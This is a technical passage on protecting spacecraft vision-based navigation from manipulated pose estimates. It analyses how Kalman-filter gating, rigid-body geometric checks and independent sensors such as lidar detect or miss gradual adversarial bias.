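Spacecraft can also reject a bad pose estimate without an attack detector. A Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation, predicts where the target should be, compares this with the new measurement, and combines the two. It gives more weight to whichever has the smaller uncertainty. Before combining them, it can score the disagreement:

score = (measured range − predicted range)² / σ²

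Here σ is the combined uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is correct, 99% of unmanipulated range readings score below 6.63. The filter can reject any reading that scores higher, but it will also reject one unmanipulated reading in a hundred.

Suppose the predicted range is 30.0 metres and σ is 0.5 metres. A reading of 31.5 metres scores (1.5/0.5)² = 9, so the filter rejects it. A reading of 31.0 metres scores (1.0/0.5)² = 4, so it passes. Any reading within about 1.29 metres of the prediction would also pass.

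How far an accepted reading moves the estimate depends on how σ divides between prediction and measurement. With uncertainties of 0.3 metres for the prediction and 0.4 metres for the measurement, the combined value is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. The filter then moves its estimate by a fraction called the gain:

gain = 0.3² / 0.5² = 0.36

A reading of 31.0 metres changes the estimate from 30.0 to 30.36 metres. If the true range stays at 30.0 metres and every reading is 31.0, the estimate settles at 31.0 metres, one metre too high.

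An attacker who can follow the filter's estimates can do more damage by keeping each reading one metre above the latest prediction. Each reading scores 4, passes, and moves the estimate another 0.36 metres. The error exceeds the one-metre tolerance for the end of the simulated approach after three frames and reaches 3.6 metres after ten. This example tracks only range and keeps the uncertainties fixed. A real filter also estimates speed, so the attack could corrupt that too, and the error would keep growing if the vehicle then coasted.

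The same check can prevent recovery. After six such frames, the estimate is 2.16 metres too high. When the attack stops, a correct reading of 30.0 metres scores (2.16/0.5)² ≈ 19, and the filter rejects it. After a late alarm, the software should therefore return to an estimate saved before the attack began.

In its general guidance on navigation filters, NASA (2020) recommends several features that would help after an alarm. Operators should be able to override the automatic rejection of measurements and reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. The spacecraft should also keep a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the start, so it can restart the filter without new data from the ground. During a fast approach, onboard software would have to take these steps itself. An old backup would also have accumulated errors.

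Testing several readings together makes a steady pull easier to detect. Without an attack, the disagreements should average about zero. With σ = 0.5 metres, the average of ten independent disagreements has an uncertainty of 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16 metres, so an average of one metre would stand out. The attacker could respond by keeping the average below the new 99% limit of about 0.41 metres. Each reading would then move the estimate by about 0.15 metres, and the error would take seven frames to exceed a metre.

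Neural network errors are often not independent, which weakens this test. Francesch Huc and D'Amico (2026), in *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter*, note that their network's errors are correlated over time, although the filter treats them as independent. A network that misjudges one shadowed view will probably misjudge the next in the same direction. Engineers would have to relax the limit to avoid false alarms, which would let an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected.

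### Filters combined with pose networks

Cassinis and colleagues applied the motion check to individual points on the target. Their network locates the corners of the Tango satellite and the tips of its antennas, and the filter compares each point with its predicted place in the image. A point has two coordinates, so the limit differs from the one for range:

limit = −2·ln(p)

Here p is the share of correct points that engineers are willing to reject. For p = 0.01 the limit is 9.21.

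On laboratory photographs of two simulated trajectories, the average position errors after two orbits were 0.25 and 0.38 metres, and the orientation errors were 14 and 9 degrees. On these photographs, the filter's estimates diverged immediately after the start unless it could adjust the measurement uncertainty according to recent disagreements. The orientation estimate also jumped in a run on synthetic images, and Cassinis and colleagues suspect that wrong measurements had contaminated the filter. They tested the system under difficult lighting but did not test it against deliberate attacks.

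Park and D'Amico use a similar filter, but theirs adjusts the uncertainty of the predicted motion, which could matter under attack. In the range example, suppose either adjustment doubles σ to 1.0 metre. The reading of 31.5 metres now scores 2.25 and passes. If the filter assigns the whole increase to the measurement, the gain falls to 0.09 and the estimate moves by 0.14 metres. If it assigns the increase to the prediction, the gain rises to 0.84 and the estimate moves by 1.26 metres. An attacker might therefore try to create moderate disagreements first and larger errors afterwards. This attack has not been demonstrated and would need to be tested.

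Park and D'Amico also retrain the network in flight on every tenth image, using the filter's estimates as the correct answers. These answers cover all the points, including any the filter has rejected. This helps when the network is wrong and the filter is right. If an attacker has shifted the filter's estimate, however, the network will learn the false position, and the error could persist after the attack.

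Francesch Huc and D'Amico address the harder case of a target whose shape is unknown. Their network estimates how the pose changes between two images. In 550 simulated trials with 11 spacecraft absent from its training, the median errors were 3.7 degrees in orientation and, in relative orbit, 2.2% of the range. To correct slow drift, the system sometimes compares the current image with a much older view of the same side of the target. It accepts the resulting rotation if its score is at most 40, whereas the usual 99% limit for a rotation is 11.3.

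The limit is deliberately loose because, after a long drift, even a correct measurement disagrees strongly with the prediction. A loose limit could also help a filter recover from an attack. But it would also let through larger false rotations, so the best limit depends on whether drift or manipulation is the greater danger.

Research on groups of robots deals with attacks more directly. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) describes a filter that treats an image corrupted by an attack as a missing measurement and continues with motion estimates from a camera and inertial sensors. It also notes that errors from attacks do not follow the normal distribution that a standard Kalman filter assumes. A 99% limit therefore describes how often the filter accepts unmanipulated readings, but not how often it stops an attack.

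When the robots' object detector reports several possible positions, the filter uses the one closest to its prediction. This removes obvious errors, but it also favours a false position that an attacker places near the prediction.

### Points that must fit a rigid body

A geometric check can detect errors in a single image. Khalil and colleagues trained a network to find known points on the docking port of the International Space Station, using 28 points in synthetic images and 12 on a laboratory mock-up. The station is rigid, so the distances between these points are fixed and only some arrangements of them in an image correspond to a possible pose.

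The program draws four points at random, calculates the pose that fits them, and predicts where all the points should appear. It then counts the points that lie within 4 pixels of their predicted positions, which is about two standard deviations of the network's normal error. After up to 1,000 draws, it keeps the pose with the most matching points and refines it using only those points.

The table compares the results on two laboratory approaches with those of an earlier network that estimates the pose directly.

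| Method | Position error, % of range | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| Known points and geometric check | 0.28 and 0.30 | 1.08° and 1.14° |
| Direct estimate | 1.02 and 1.17 | 1.65° and 0.86° |

The geometric method was clearly more accurate on position, with an error of about 3 centimetres at 10 metres, but on orientation each method was more accurate once. Khalil and colleagues trained their network on ten other approaches from the same laboratory, so the test involved little domain gap.

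They did not attack either method, so the greater resistance they suggest is untested. The geometric check should help against an attack that scatters a few points. It offers less protection if the attacker can move most of the points consistently. If seven of 12 points fit the same false pose, the check would choose that pose over the one supported by the five correct points.

Such a shift can be small. The laboratory camera has a focal length of about 577 pixels, so at a range of 10 metres, a point half a metre from the centre of the port appears 577 × 0.5/10 ≈ 28.9 pixels from the centre of the image. At 11 metres, it would appear 26.2 pixels from the centre. Moving every such point inwards by less than 3 pixels would make the port seem a metre farther away, and the points would still fit a rigid body perfectly.

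A filter could catch this shift if it were sudden. With a combined uncertainty of 0.05 metres, which would be plausible for such an accurate system, a one-metre jump scores 400. The attacker would have to move the points consistently and also introduce the error gradually. Testing the two checks together against an attacker who knows both would be a useful next experiment.

Khalil and colleagues plan to add limits on implausible motion and to adapt the 4-pixel limit to each image, possibly by setting it to the 90th percentile of the points' errors. If the software calculated that percentile from an attacked image, it would keep about nine-tenths of the points however large their errors were. An upper bound on the limit would exclude points with very large errors.

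### Comparing different sensors

An independent sensor can reveal a slow attack that the motion check misses. In the range example, the spacecraft could also carry a lidar with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres, compared with 0.4 metres for the camera. The difference between their readings would then have an uncertainty of √(0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.41 metres, and the 99% limit on that difference would be about 1.06 metres.

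If the lidar shows the true 30.0 metres, the attacker's first reading of 31.0 metres passes the comparison with it. The second reading, set one metre above the filter's new prediction, is 31.36 metres and fails that comparison. The filter alone would have accepted both. The check works only if the software compares the two sensors directly, because the attack has already shifted the filter's prediction.

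Khalil and colleagues review several sensors that could provide such a check. One lidar system estimated motion with errors below 1% of the range and 0.29 degrees on average, taking 60 milliseconds per frame. Thermal cameras are useful in shadow and glare. Event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images, can work in harsh light. One located a docking port with an average error of 8.58 pixels in conditions that saturated more than 30% of the pixels in ordinary images. These studies concern navigation in difficult conditions, and Khalil and colleagues do not report using any of the sensors to detect an attack on a camera.

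Two sensors provide little protection if the same change affects both. A false marking on the target appears in the images of every visible-light camera with a view of it. Strong light could disturb both an ordinary camera and an event camera. Lidar measures the travel time of light, so paint that misleads a camera would usually not change the lidar's distance reading, although a very dark surface could weaken the returning signal. Paint can also change how much heat a surface gives off, so it can affect a thermal camera too.

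The two sensors may also be linked through software, if a component on the shared bus can falsify both sensors' messages or if a perturbation that causes errors in one network also does so in another trained on the same synthetic images. One system in the review by Khalil and colleagues feeds visible and thermal images into a single network. This can improve accuracy, but it leaves no separate thermal estimate for comparison.

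When two sensors disagree, the spacecraft has to work out which one is wrong. A third sensor can settle this by majority vote, but two similar cameras fooled by the same marking would outvote a correct lidar. Engineers should therefore count how many independent ways the spacecraft can measure the target, rather than how many sensors it has.

A spacecraft with only one camera could still check a suspicious range estimate by moving. In the system that Francesch Huc and D'Amico designed, the camera is mounted away from the vehicle's centre, so rolling the vehicle moves the camera by a known distance of up to 0.36 metres. That movement changes the direction to the target by 2.1 degrees at a range of 10 metres, but by only 0.7 degrees at 30 metres. They use this change to measure distance, but it could also expose a target that appears to have the wrong size. An attacker who controls every pixel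 could imitate the expected change, but would have to match the false image to the vehicle's movement in every frame.
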